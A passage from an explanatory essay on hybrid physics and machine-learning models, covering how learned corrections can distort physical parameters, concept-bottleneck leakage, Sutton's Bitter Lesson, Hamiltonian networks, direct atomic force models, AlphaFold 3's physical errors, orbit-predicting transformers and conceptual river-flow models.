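Their results for a swinging pendulum with friction show how hard it is to predict whether the network will improve the estimate of a physical quantity. When they added the network to an equation that ignored friction, the error in the pendulum's natural period fell from 13.2% to 4.5%. But *Deep augmented physical models*, Le Guen's slides on the same work, gives an example in which the error in the period rose from 5.7% to 12.4% while the prediction error fell by about a quarter. Someone who looked only at the forecasts would have concluded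 that the model had improved.

Takeishi found a more extreme case in measurements from a wind tunnel. The physical part of the model contained a ratio between 0 and 1 that describes the airflow from the fans, and the tunnel's makers suggest a value of 0.7. The estimate from ordinary training was off by 0.70, which puts it close to zero, while a better training method reduced the error to 0.02. But the prediction errors of the two models differed by about 4%.

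Takeishi also chose which version of each trained model to report by comparing its parameters with their known or reference values. The usual practice is to choose the version that predicts best on held-out data, but in these experiments prediction accuracy was a poor guide to parameter accuracy. An engineer using a model to find an unknown parameter has no reference value, and so would probably get larger errors than those published.

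### Choosing the smallest correction

The best-known remedy is Yin and colleagues' own method, APHYNITY. Among all the combinations of equation and network that fit the data, it selects the one in which the network contributes least. In practice, training minimises

size of g + λ · prediction error

and raises λ as it goes on, so that the fit becomes steadily more important. In the tank, any model that fits must have g(x) = (k − 0.5)·x. This is smallest when it is zero, at k = 0.5, so the method finds the right answer. It also worked on the complete chemical equation, where the parameter error fell from 25.4% to 0.096%.

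Yin and colleagues prove that under mild conditions the smallest correction is unique. But the method finds the member of the physical family closest to the system's actual behaviour, which need not be the one with the true parameters.

Suppose the tank has no lid, and evaporation removes heat at a rate of 0.3x, which nobody has modelled. The walls still have k = 0.5, but the water now cools at 0.8x. The smallest correction is again zero, this time at k = 0.8. The forecasts are perfect, but k is 60% too high because evaporation affects the temperature exactly as a leakier wall would. If the engineer insulates the walls and halves the heat loss through them, the model predicts cooling at 0.4x, while the real tank cools at 0.25x + 0.3x = 0.55x. Yin and colleagues suggest that the size of the network's contribution is a good indication of how incomplete the equation is, but here the contribution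 is zero even though the equation omits evaporation.

An effect only has to resemble a change in k for some of it to end up there. Suppose evaporation instead removes heat at 0.01x². If the readings are spread evenly between 0 and A degrees, the correction is smallest when

k = 0.5 + ¾ · 0.01 · A

The estimate is 0.8 with readings up to 40 degrees and 0.65 with readings up to 20 degrees. The walls are the same in both cases, so a number meant to describe them depends on how hot the water was when someone collected the data.

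This probably explains a failure that Takeishi reports without giving a reason. In a simulated spring, the Duffing oscillator, the force is the sum of a linear term, proportional to the displacement, and a cubic term, proportional to its cube. The hybrid's equation contained only the linear term, whose true coefficient was 1. Choosing the smallest correction gave an error of 0.187 in that coefficient. Displacement and its cube always have the same sign, so the linear term can account for part of the missing cubic term.

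Takeishi's alternative is to look for a simple correction instead of a small one. Each training step finds a slight change to the network's weights that makes the predictions worse, works out how to reduce the error from there, and applies that adjustment to the original weights. This produces a network whose predictions stay accurate when its weights change slightly. Takeishi reasons that a network can usually compensate for a wrong physical parameter only with finely tuned weights, which this procedure avoids. The method reduced the error on the Duffing oscillator to 0.013, and it needs no redesign for each new way of combining equations and networks. On the simpler pendulum task, however, it was less accurate than choosing the smallest correction. It would not help with the open tank either, because k = 0.8 with no correction is also the simplest explanation there. Takeishi acknowledges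 that no such method can guarantee the correct value without specific assumptions about how the data arose.

### Fitting the physics first

Engineers can also train in two phases. They fit the equation alone, then freeze its parameters and train the network on the remaining errors. For the closed tank, the first phase gives k = 0.5 and leaves the network nothing to learn. For the open tank, it gives k = 0.8 because the equation has no other way to account for evaporation.

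*Hybrid Physics-AI Framework of Body Center of Mass Dynamics from Wrist-Worn Sensors* (Que, Breschi and Wang, 2026) compares this approach with joint training for estimating how a person's centre of mass accelerates from a motion sensor on the wrist. The physical model treats the body as four linked segments, from the forearm to the centre of mass, and has 27 parameters, including the distances between neighbouring segments. Ten volunteers walked in six ways and also stood up and sat down.

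When the researchers trained the physical model alone, the distances were between 0.1 and 0.3 metres, which is plausible for a human body. When they then trained it together with a network, with a penalty for disagreement between the two, the distances grew to about 0.5 metres on average, and some reached 0.6 to 0.9 metres. In a second version of joint training, only the network learned from the measured accelerations, while the physical model was trained only to agree with the network, and some of the distances shrank almost to zero.

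Models trained with the first kind of joint training were about as accurate as the two-phase models, so checking accuracy would not have revealed the stretched body. They were also less affected when the researchers added random noise to the sensor readings. The two-phase models got much worse, probably because the physical model is very sensitive to this noise and passes its errors on. An engineer may therefore have to choose between parameters that make sense and predictions that hold up with a noisy sensor.

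Even when the distances give the body plausible proportions, the wrist data do not show that they are correct. Que and colleagues calculated that the 27 parameters could usually affect the output in only 16 to 20 independent ways, so several combinations of parameters give much the same predictions even without a network.

A less rigid version of the same remedy lets the physical parameters move during joint training but penalises them for drifting from the first fit. Hassaballa and Lazar (2026), in *PE-MHL*, use it to build models from modular layers. They start with a physical model, add a small network to correct it, then another to correct what is left, and so on. At each stage the loss is

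prediction error + λ · (distance of the earlier parameters from their previous values)²

They illustrate the need for the penalty by fitting a curve with the sum of a cubic polynomial, which stands in for the physics, and a network. Without the penalty, the sum fitted the data well, but the polynomial and the network became rough inverses of each other. With the penalty, the polynomial kept its original shape and the network learned the remainder.

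Hassaballa and Lazar also prove that adding modules in this way never increases the error on the training data. On a laboratory model helicopter, the modular version had less than a twentieth of the squared test error of a single large network. Both results are good reasons to use the method, but they concern prediction. The penalty keeps a parameter close to its first estimate, so in the open tank it would hold k near 0.8. The penalty would help more if the engineer anchored k to an independent value, such as one calculated from the wall's known thickness and material.

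### Limiting what the network can do

Another approach is to limit the network's contribution directly, as Baier, Boukhers and Staab (2021) did for a simulated patrol ship and a real quadcopter in *Hybrid Physics and Deep Learning Model for Interpretable Vehicle State Prediction*. They fitted a physical model first, added a network to correct it, and capped the range of the network's output at a percentage of the physical model's range. Caps of about 15% for the ship and about 8% for the quadcopter gave nearly the same accuracy as no cap. However, a plain network predicted the quadcopter's motion better than any of the hybrids.

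Unlike the penalties, a cap is a hard constraint, so the network cannot move any prediction by more than a known amount. Baier and colleagues also use the size of the cap as their measure of interpretability, which is harder to justify. If the network in the closed tank can contribute at most 15% of the wall term, k can still lie anywhere between 0.43 and 0.59. In the open tank, k must lie between 0.70 and 0.94, which excludes the true value of 0.5. The cap is too tight for the network to represent evaporation, so the wall term has to account for it. Baier and colleagues say that certifying such a system would also require knowing how the network can fail, and they leave what it has learned to future work.

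Kuang and Lin restrict the kind of correction the network can make rather than how large the correction can be. They design the learned part so that it cannot imitate the physical part, whatever values training finds. The two outputs must be *orthogonal*, meaning that their product averages to zero over time. The learned output must also be orthogonal to the changes in the physical output caused by adjusting the physical parameters. When both conditions hold, the best hybrid has the same physical parameters as the best physical model on its own.

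Their example is a pendulum driven by a regular push. The physical model is a linear approximation, which can respond only at the frequency of the push. They built the learned part to respond only at three times that frequency, five times, and so on. With moderate pushes, adding the learned part cut the physical model's error on new data from 12.5% to 6.3%. With large pushes, the linear approximation broke down, and the error was about 90% with or without the learned part.

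Kuang and Lin regard the second result as a success, a reasonable view for anyone overseeing the system. A more flexible network might have fitted the large swings without anyone noticing that the physics no longer applied. But the guarantee holds only for regular pushes of a set strength, and it requires a learned part designed for the purpose. It also would not reveal the open tank's evaporation, because the wall equation fits that data perfectly with the wrong k.

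### Measuring the hidden quantity

Finding k in the open tank requires a new kind of data. If the engineer puts a heat-flow sensor on the wall, its readings give k·x directly, and k comes out at 0.5 whether or not the tank has a lid. The thermometer shows total cooling of 0.8x, so the network must supply the other 0.3x, and it now represents only evaporation. Takeishi remarks that learning a hybrid model would be trivial if the output of its physical part were observed. But engineers often turn to hybrid models because they cannot measure that output, or can do so only at great expense.

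An experiment can sometimes replace the sensor. Suppose the engineer records the open tank before and after adding insulation that is known to halve the wall loss, and requires one k and one g to fit both runs:

−k·x + g(x) = −0.8x
−(k/2)·x + g(x) = −0.55x

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes g and leaves −(k/2)·x = −0.25x, so k = 0.5. The network can no longer compensate for an error in k, because it would need a different function for each run. This works only if the insulation halves the wall loss and doesn't affect evaporation, but an engineer can check both assumptions on the equipment.

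The table compares the remedies on the two tanks. The true value of k is 0.5 in both.

| Remedy | k with the lid on | k with unmodelled evaporation |
|---|---|---|
| None | any value | any value |
| Choose the smallest correction | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Fit the physics first | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Penalise drift from the first fit | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Cap the network at 15% of the wall term | 0.43 to 0.59 | 0.70 to 0.94 |
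| Measure the wall loss, or change it by a known amount | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first four remedies all rely on a preference about how to divide the work between the equation and the network. Such a preference helps when the equation is nearly complete, and it is far better than leaving the division to chance. But only the remedy in the last row adds evidence about the wall.

### When the named quantities are human concepts

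The same problem arises when designers build in human concepts instead of physical parameters. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained networks to identify birds and to grade knee X-rays in two steps. The first step scores concepts people chose, such as wing colour, and the second uses only those scores to give an answer. A person can read the scores and correct any that are wrong, and the answer changes accordingly.

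The weakness is that a score can carry more information than its name suggests. Suppose a model gives crows 0.91 for "black wings" and blackbirds 0.97, and its second step has learned to separate the two species at 0.94. Both scores look like a confident yes. If an expert sees that the wings in a photograph of a crow are black and raises the score to 1, the answer changes from crow to blackbird, so a true correction makes the prediction wrong, as halving k did in the tank.

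Concept scores can carry information beyond the concepts they are named for, which researchers call *leakage*. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues demonstrated it in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021). They trained a network on handwritten 4s and 5s to produce a score for each of those two digits, then used only those scores to classify the other eight digits as odd or even. The scores worked better than chance, which they would not have done if they held only the named concepts. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues traced concept scores back to the pixels that influenced them and found that the pixels often had no clear connection with the concept.

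Rounding every score to yes or no would prevent the confusion between the crow and the blackbird, but with a hundred concepts, the pattern of wrong answers can still carry information. Rounding may also reduce accuracy when the list of concepts is incomplete. If no concept on the list separates the two species, a model can tell them apart only by using a score for something other than its stated purpose. A missing concept therefore has much the same effect as the missing evaporation.

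Later work has made leakage easier to measure. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) defines one measure for the extra information that concept scores carry about the final answer and another for the extra information they carry about each other. Both strongly predicted how a model behaved when someone corrected its concepts. The team also tested a popular variant that represents each concept with a list of numbers instead of a single score, and found substantial leakage with every setting they tried.

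Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that training a score to predict its concept does not stop it from encoding other things. To reduce this extra information, they add a term to the training loss that penalises it. This is only a soft constraint, so anyone who wants to rely on correcting the concepts still has to test the effects of those corrections.

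## The case that data and scale should replace structure

A network can distort the equations around it, and the equations may be wrong to begin with. Some researchers conclude that engineers should build in less structure and give a large network more data. The best-known argument for this is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. It reviews 70 years of AI research and finds the same pattern several times. Researchers build in what they know about a problem, which helps at first, but then progress levels off and a general method that can use more computing power overtakes their approach.

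### Why built-in knowledge might stop helping

The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. Twenty years later, programs that combined search with learning from self-play also outdid hand-encoded knowledge in Go. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and other features.

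Sutton argues that researchers tend to work as if their computing budget were fixed, which makes human knowledge look like the only way to improve a system. But computing keeps getting cheaper, and built-in knowledge tends to complicate methods in ways that make them worse at using extra computation. He therefore wants designers to build in only general ways of discovering things, chiefly search and learning. He would leave out concepts such as space, objects and symmetries, which would exclude much of the physics in a hybrid model.

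A simple calculation shows when this argument should hold. Let n be the number of training runs, and suppose a hybrid's error is 0.04 + 1/n while a plain network's is 10/n. The hybrid learns faster, but its equations are slightly wrong, and no amount of data removes the 0.04. With 100 runs, the hybrid's error is 0.05 and the network's is 0.10. The two errors are equal at 225 runs, and with 1,000 runs the hybrid's error is 0.041 and the network's is 0.010.

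If the equations are exactly right, the 0.04 disappears and the network never catches up. Sutton's argument is therefore strong against knowledge that is only roughly true, such as a textbook growth formula, and much weaker against conservation of mass. Even the 1997 chess program needed the rules for how the pieces move, though search made human advice about how to play well unnecessary. Enforcing a true law can still be a poor choice if it takes so much computation that the network could have learned more by using that computation to train on data.

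In 2019, Sutton noted that computer vision still used one piece of built-in structure, convolution, which applies the same small filter across the whole image. *Vision transformers* lack that structure, and they outperform convolutional networks once the dataset and the model are large enough. Eli Mann makes this point in an appendix to *The Fundamental Wisdom of the Middle Way* (2025), an essay by Corin Wagen, his cofounder at the scientific software company Rowan. Mann expects the same change in molecular simulation, but only with larger datasets, because molecules can vary in more ways than images.

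All of Sutton's examples are about performance, such as winning games or transcribing speech correctly. His essay doesn't discuss whether the winning systems can be controlled or verified. A very large network might forecast a bioreactor's behavior better than any hybrid model and still predict growth in a tank with no cells.

### Hamiltonian networks: which constraint deserves the credit?

Physicists can describe many mechanical systems with one function, the Hamiltonian H(q, p), which gives the total energy for positions q and momenta p. The motion follows from its slopes:

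dq/dt = ∂H/∂p
dp/dt = −∂H/∂q

As the system moves, H changes at the rate

(∂H/∂q)·(dq/dt) + (∂H/∂p)·(dp/dt) = (∂H/∂q)·(∂H/∂p) − (∂H/∂p)·(∂H/∂q) = 0

so the energy stays constant. A *Hamiltonian neural network*, a design that Greydanus and co-workers published in 2019, learns a function Ĥ and derives the motion from it in the same way. It conserves Ĥ for any weights, which makes this a hard constraint. Such networks forecast pendulums and similar systems much better than networks that learn the motion directly, and researchers commonly gave the credit to energy conservation.

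Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022) tested that explanation in *Deconstructing the Inductive Biases of Hamiltonian Neural Networks* by separating the design into its parts. Their baseline was a *neural ODE*, a network that outputs the rate of change of the system's state, from which a standard solver computes the path. They simulated pendulums made of several links or springs and tested each model on forecasts 20 times as long as those in its training.

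Among models with the same forecasting error, the Hamiltonian networks conserved the true energy no better than the neural ODEs, and in both the energy error grew roughly in proportion to time. This is because a Hamiltonian network conserves the energy function it learned, Ĥ, and not the true one, H. For example, suppose a mass on a spring has H = p²/2 + q²/2 and the network learns Ĥ = p²/2 + 1.1·q²/2. If the mass starts at rest at q = 1, the true energy is 0.5 and Ĥ is 0.55. When the mass passes q = 0, conservation of Ĥ requires p²/2 = 0.55, so the true energy is now 0.55, which is 10% too high even though the model has obeyed its hard constraint exactly.

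Hamiltonian motion is also *symplectic*. If you mark a patch of nearby starting states on a graph of position against momentum, the patch may stretch and bend as the system moves, but its area stays the same. Gruver and colleagues trained the neural ODE with a penalty for departing from this property. Even at its best setting, the penalty brought negligible benefit, and in some cases the networks that were closer to symplectic made worse forecasts.

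It did help to build in the much simpler fact that position changes at a rate equal to velocity. Physicists call this second-order structure, because forces then affect position only through acceleration. When Gruver and colleagues built dq/dt = v into the neural ODE, so that the network had to learn only the acceleration, it matched the Hamiltonian network on many of the systems. The Hamiltonian network still did better on systems described by angles, such as a chain of rigid links, because the formula for their energy is much simpler than the formula for their acceleration and so is easier to learn.

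The simpler model was also more widely useful. On pendulums with drag, it matched a Hamiltonian network extended to handle friction, and it used a fraction of the parameters. On simulated robots in the MuJoCo physics engine, the Hamiltonian networks did worse than the plain neural ODEs on every system, and the model with second-order structure did best.

These results partly support Sutton, since the more elaborate constraint added little and sometimes hindered the model. But dq/dt = v is also imposed structure, and it holds for every mechanical system, with or without friction. The study also shows why "conserves energy" is not enough reason to approve a model. The guarantee covers only a quantity the network has learned, and it wasn't the main reason for the good forecasts.

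More recent work has improved Hamiltonian networks by adding another kind of structure. *Improving Hamiltonian Learning Through Local Energy Decomposition* (Li, Yang and Allen-Blanchette, 2026) tested networks at higher energies than they were trained on. On five of six simulated systems, a standard Hamiltonian network had a normalised error between 1.2 and 1.8. An error of 1 is about as large as the natural variation in the motion, so these forecasts were close to worthless. The paper's own network splits the energy into kinetic and potential parts, and builds each part from small functions that depend only on neighbouring components. Its error stayed below 0.2 on all six systems and was almost zero on the pendulum. For the pendulum, the network's formula already fixes how kinetic energy depends on momentum, so the network doesn't have to extrapolate when the pendulum spins faster.

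Li and colleagues then removed one feature at a time and tested the network on a chain of eight masses joined by nonlinear springs, at energies similar to those in training. The error rose from 0.0049 to 0.038 without the split between kinetic and potential energy, and to 0.055 without the local functions. All versions were still Hamiltonian, so energy conservation cannot explain the differences. However, the test systems favour built-in physics because they are small simulations, they conserve energy, and the network can observe their complete state.

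### Forces between atoms

Chemists simulate molecules by computing the force on every atom, moving the atoms a tiny step and repeating. Quantum-mechanical calculations give accurate forces but are slow, so researchers train networks to imitate them. A *conservative* model predicts the total energy V and calculates the force on each atom from the slope of V, f = −∂V/∂r. A *direct* model outputs the forces themselves. Conservative models need two to three times as much computation per prediction because they have to calculate the slope. Researchers have now built several general-purpose models that predict forces directly, hoping that a network trained on enough data will learn to conserve energy anyway.

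Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti (2025), in *The dark side of the forces*, examined what happens when people use such models in simulations. If a force comes from an energy, an atom that moves around and returns to its starting point gains nothing overall. A directly predicted force offers no such guarantee. Suppose a particle of mass 1 circles anticlockwise around a point, where the true force is (−x, −y), and a network predicts

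f = (−x − 0.004·y, −y + 0.004·x)

The error is only 0.4% of the force, but it always pushes in the direction of travel. Each lap adds about 2.5% to the particle's energy, so the energy doubles after about 28 laps.

A mathematical test can detect the fault without running a simulation. If a force comes from an energy, its x-component must change with y at the same rate as its y-component changes with x. In the example, these rates are −0.004 and +0.004. Bigi and colleagues turn the mismatch into a score from 0, for a conservative force, to 1, for a force with no conservative part. The example scores 0.004, the same as the direct model they trained specifically on liquid water. ORB, a general-purpose direct model that led several materials benchmarks at the time, scored 0.015.

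The specially trained direct model looked acceptable on the usual accuracy test, with force errors about 30% larger than those of the matching conservative model. But when the researchers simulated water with no energy entering or leaving, the direct model heated the water by about 7 degrees per picosecond (a trillionth of a second). ORB, which had not been trained on the same water data, heated it ten times as fast. Bigi and colleagues call direct forces "entirely useless" for this type of simulation.

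A simulated thermostat can remove the extra heat and provides a direct test of controllability. A local thermostat adjusts each atom separately, while a global one adjusts all the atoms together. The table shows how many degrees the water was above or below its target of 300 kelvin. A shorter response time means a stronger thermostat. One femtosecond is a thousandth of a picosecond.

| Forces and thermostat | All atoms | Hydrogen | Oxygen |
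|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, local, 1,000 femtoseconds | +12.8 | +11.2 | +16.2 |
| Direct, local, 100 femtoseconds | +1.4 | +1.3 | +1.6 |
| Direct, local, 10 femtoseconds | +0.1 | 0.0 | +0.2 |
| Direct, global, 10 femtoseconds | +0.3 | −4.4 | +9.9 |
| Direct with regular conservative corrections, global, 10 femtoseconds | 0.0 | −0.1 | +0.1 |

The strongest local thermostat fixed the temperature but made the molecules diffuse about five times too slowly. That cancels the time saved by predicting forces directly and makes the simulation useless for measuring rates. The global thermostat disturbed the motion less and brought the average temperature close to the target, but it left the hydrogen atoms too cold and the oxygen atoms too hot. With ORB the errors were reversed. The hydrogen was 36 degrees too hot and the oxygen 70 degrees too cold, but the average was only 1 degree off, so checking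 the average alone would have missed the problem.

Some physical constraints cause less trouble than this when designers leave them out. For example, the forces on a molecule should rotate with it, and some recent models learn this from rotated examples instead of having it built in. Bigi and colleagues see little problem with that change, because a user can easily test for the error and correct it. Energy conservation is harder to check. The full test needs the derivative of every force with respect to every coordinate, which can take 3,000 evaluations for 1,000 atoms. Leaving a constraint to training is therefore safer when users can check afterwards, with little computation, that the model obeys it.

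Conservative models may also be easier to judge in advance. Bigi and colleagues cite Fu and co-workers, who found that a model's test error better predicted its performance on practical tasks when the model could run stable simulations that conserve energy.

Bigi and colleagues suggest using both kinds of force. They first train a network to predict forces directly, which takes little compute, and then continue training it to derive them from an energy. The resulting model is as accurate as one that was conservative from the start and takes much less time to train. In a simulation, it can use fast direct forces at most steps and apply a conservative correction at every eighth. This takes only about 20% longer than using direct forces alone, and the thermostat then works properly (last row of the table).

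Bigi and colleagues write that the field's "bitter-lesson moment" may be coming, and they expect larger datasets and better models to make the faults less severe. Greater accuracy would slow the drift but not stop it. If the error on the circling particle were ten times smaller, its energy would still double, after about 280 laps instead of 28.

### Protein structure without built-in geometry

Google DeepMind removed some of the built-in geometry from AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins, between versions 2 and 3. *Spliceosomal Sm core assembly* describes how AlphaFold 2 modelled the twist around chemical bonds and positioned the protein's backbone and side chains step by step. According to *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of drug-design methods, AlphaFold 3 replaced this with a *diffusion module* that works directly on the coordinates of the atoms.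 Diffusion models start from random noise and refine it in stages. A network that places each atom freely can change the length of a bond or turn part of a molecule into its mirror image, which twisting a bond cannot do.

The new version, AlphaFold 3, predicts how proteins fit together with drugs, DNA and other molecules. Atom positions are a convenient format for this because they work for any molecule. A common benchmark, PoseBusters, tests whether a model can place a small molecule correctly in a protein. *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery* reports that AlphaFold 3 came within 2 ångströms of the true position in 80.5% of cases, and in 93.2% when it was given the location of the binding pocket. The drug-design review describes this as substantially better than classical docking, the older method of fitting molecules into proteins. On accuracy,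 AlphaFold 3 is one of the better cases for Sutton's view.

*Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson and colleagues, 2024) reports two kinds of physical error in the system's predictions. The first is in handedness. Many molecules exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, a property called *chirality*, and the wrong form of a drug may not work. AlphaFold 3 got the handedness wrong in 4.4% of the benchmark, even though its input included reference structures with the correct handedness and the developers penalised handedness errors when ranking its candidate predictions. The system also sometimes put atoms on top of each other, and in extreme cases whole protein chains overlapped. A ranking penalty made these clashes rarer, and almost all that remained were in very large complexes of proteins with DNA or RNA.

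Ranking is a weak safeguard because it can't help when every candidate the model produces has an error. The 4.4% average may also hide large differences between types of molecule. *Physical Implausibility of Carbohydrate Ligands in Results of Deep Learning-Based Cofolding Methods* notes that the original paper did not break the figure down, and that carbohydrates contain an unusual amount of chiral detail. If a model had an independent 1% chance of error at each chiral centre, it would make at least one error in almost 10% of molecules with ten centres.

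A model may predict correct geometry without having learned why molecules bind. *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* tested this by altering proteins and the small molecules that bind to them. In some tests, the researchers changed the protein's binding pocket so that the molecule should have fit poorly, because of electrical forces or a lack of space. The models often put the molecule in the pocket anyway. They sometimes moved it partly out, but were generally biased towards the original arrangement.

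This is a failure of controllability, like the bioreactor forecast that went wrong when someone tripled the feed. Drug designers want to know what will happen if they change a molecule or if a mutation changes its target. A model that has learned which molecules usually go with which pockets can score well on known pairs without being able to predict either. The GPCR study also notes that some benchmark cases may resemble the training data too closely for the scores to show how a model would do on new ones.

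Developers have begun to add physical knowledge back. Wagen's essay describes Boltz-1x, a later model that steers its predictions towards physically valid structures as it generates them. The drug-design review also reports work on guiding predictions with chemical restraints. Both methods keep the large learned model and correct its output. They should reduce geometric errors, but a structure with perfect bond lengths and no overlapping atoms can still place a molecule in a pocket that would repel it.

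### A network that predicts orbits

Planetary motion is a cleaner test than drug binding, where it is hard to say exactly what a model should have learned. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated 10 million sequences of planets orbiting their suns under Newton's laws. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, to predict the next positions from the earlier ones. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999 on solar systems it had not seen.

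Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits very well, by treating them as ellipses, but he did not know what force produced them. Newton's law of gravitation gives that force:

F ∝ m₁·m₂/r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The law explains the ellipses and also applies to problems unrelated to orbits. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether their network had learned something like Newton's law or only something like Kepler's ellipses.

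The researchers reasoned that if their network already represented masses, distances and velocities, it should need few examples to learn about forces. So they trained it further on 1% of the true forces in our solar system and had it predict the rest, which it did badly. They then trained it on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and used software to search for a formula that matched its outputs. The software found a different formula for each of five samples, and none was Newton's. One depended only on a single mass, not on distance. When the researchers repeated this with a model given the true masses, positions and velocities, the software found the correct law every time.

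Their experiments with the board game Othello suggest how a network can predict well while capturing little of the system that produced its data. They trained networks on records of games to predict the next move, and most of the predicted moves were legal. When they trained such a network further to reconstruct the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places, but the incorrect board frequently allowed the same legal moves as the real one. The network had learned only as much about the board as it needed to predict the next move.

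### Two replies to the orbit study

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argue that the design of the network was at fault. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated the bins as separate symbols, like words. The network therefore had to learn from data that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001. Liu and colleagues found that the trained network's internal map of positions was only roughly right, which would make it hard to compute a force that depends on distance.

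Liu and colleagues gave their own transformer ordinary continuous coordinates and added noise to its inputs during training, so that it learned to recover from small errors. They then varied how many past positions it could use. Under Newton's laws two are enough, because for a short time step Δt

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (Δt)²

and the acceleration depends on the current distance from the sun. This is the same second-order structure that made the difference in Gruver and colleagues' experiments.

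Given 100 past positions, the network encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly in its internal values (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). Given only two positions, the pattern reversed, with an R² of about 0.999 for the force. This small design change moved the network from Kepler's description towards Newton's. But the network that fitted ellipses made better long-range forecasts, because a curve through many points is less sensitive to noise.

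An engineer who chose between the two networks by accuracy would therefore choose the one that represents the force less well. When an orbiting spacecraft briefly fires its engine, it moves from one ellipse to another. A network that fits a single ellipse to positions from before and after the burn will be wrong until the old positions drop out of its memory, while a network that works from the last two positions and the force can follow the new path almost at once. Liu and colleagues also expect the Newtonian version to do better in unfamiliar situations, but they call this speculation and did not test it.

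Their result supports a compromise between Sutton and the engineers. They built in only the general ideas that nearby points are similar and that the next state depends on the recent past, not the law of gravitation. Vafa and colleagues mention a stronger version by Lemos and co-workers, who built Newton's laws of motion into a network and recovered the law of gravitation from orbital data.

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) object to the test instead. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, they argue that the original network had learned about forces and that the extra training destroyed that knowledge. They repeated the orbit experiment but left the trained network unchanged, and used a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of the network's internal values, to read out the force. On 50 sets of orbits outside the training range, the probe's output had a correlation of 0.91 with the true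 force. After the kind of further training that Vafa and colleagues used, the correlation was 0.05. A probe on the raw positions reached only 0.45, which means that much of the first probe's accuracy came from the network's own processing.

Internò and colleagues suggest that the network's internal values came to represent speed and distance less well because the further training rewarded accuracy on a narrow set of data. Every star in that set had the same mass, while the original data covered a wide range. Further training can also make a network look better than it was. In a simulation of an exploding star, where none of the original networks predicted the physics well, a linear probe on the unchanged network had a correlation of about 0.2 with the true energy. Further training raised the correlation to 0.71, which suggests that the network learned the answer during the test.

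This is a fair criticism of what the original test can show about the network's knowledge, but it is less reassuring for someone who wants to use the network. People often adapt a large pretrained model to a new task by training it further, and here the adapted model predicted forces poorly, whether it had never learned the law or had learned it and then lost it.

A probe also shows only that information is present, not that the network uses it to make predictions. Even a high correlation between a network's internal values and a physical quantity can be weak evidence of learning. In *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts*, Bao (2026) trained DreamerV3, a *world model* (a model that predicts how an environment will change), on videos of a swinging pendulum. He then searched its internal values for a quantity that stays constant during each swing, as energy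 does. The quantity he found had a correlation of about 0.97 with the true energy in three trained models, but the correlation ranged from 0.17 to as high as 0.91 in six untrained models with random weights. Bao's search could combine the internal values in more complicated ways than a linear probe can, so these figures are not directly comparable with those of Internò and colleagues.

For stronger evidence, Bao trained matching models on a pendulum with friction, which loses energy, and the same search found no constant quantity. The model trained on the frictionless pendulum had learned something close to conservation of energy. The energy-like quantity stayed almost constant while the model received real video frames, but drifted when the model had to continue from its own predictions.

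Bao then imposed the constraint without retraining the models. After each predicted step, he adjusted the model's internal state to bring the energy-like quantity back towards its starting value. This reduced the three models' error over 50 steps by 2.9% to 3.5%. Similar corrections based on random quantities usually made the forecasts much worse, with a median increase in error of 54%. The improvement from the energy-based correction is small, and it comes from one simple system. In one model, 3 of the 20 random corrections helped more than the energy-based one, and Bao does not know why.

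## Does the learned part obey the structure? Evidence from river-flow models

The algebra for the cooling tank showed that a flexible network can cancel the equations around it, but not how often this happens in practice. Hydrologists are well placed to find out because they have decades of daily rain and flow records from hundreds of rivers, simple equations that they have used since the 1970s, and a purely learned model that predicts better than those equations. They can therefore attach the same network to good equations and to bad ones, and compare what training does in each case.

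### Rain in, streamflow out

The task is to predict how much water a river carries past a gauge each day, given the weather over its *basin*, the land that drains to that point. Hydrologists express both rain and flow in millimetres, as a depth of water spread over the whole basin. Their traditional models, which they call conceptual models, treat the basin as one or more leaking tanks. With a single tank, the equations are

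dS/dt = P − α·E − Q
Q = S/k

S is the water in storage, P is the rain, Q is the flow in the river, and E is the amount that would evaporate from soil and plants if water were plentiful. The factor α adjusts E towards the amount that actually evaporates, and k, in days, sets how slowly the tank drains. With 100 mm in storage and k = 50 days, the river carries 2 mm that day.

The Simple Hydrological Model (SHM) is a more realistic version with five tanks and eight parameters. One tank holds snow and another holds soil water. The other three feed the river at different speeds, from fast runoff to slow groundwater. The soil tank passes on a share of the water that enters it:

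outflow = inflow × (s/s_max)^β

Here s is the water in the soil and s_max is the most it can hold, so wet soil passes on more of the rain than dry soil. Hydrologists normally fit the eight parameters to a basin's records and then leave them fixed.

The learned alternative is a *long short-term memory network* (LSTM). Every day it updates a list of internal numbers, its hidden states, which can carry information about a wet autumn into the winter. It has no tanks, and nothing in its design makes it conserve water.

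In the hybrids, the LSTM takes the weather and a description of the basin as input and sets new tank parameters for each day. The tanks then calculate the flow. This is a serial hybrid, like Psichogios and Ungar's bioreactor model, and conservation of water is a hard constraint.

Hydrologists score forecasts with the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE):

NSE = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences between the observed flow and its average)

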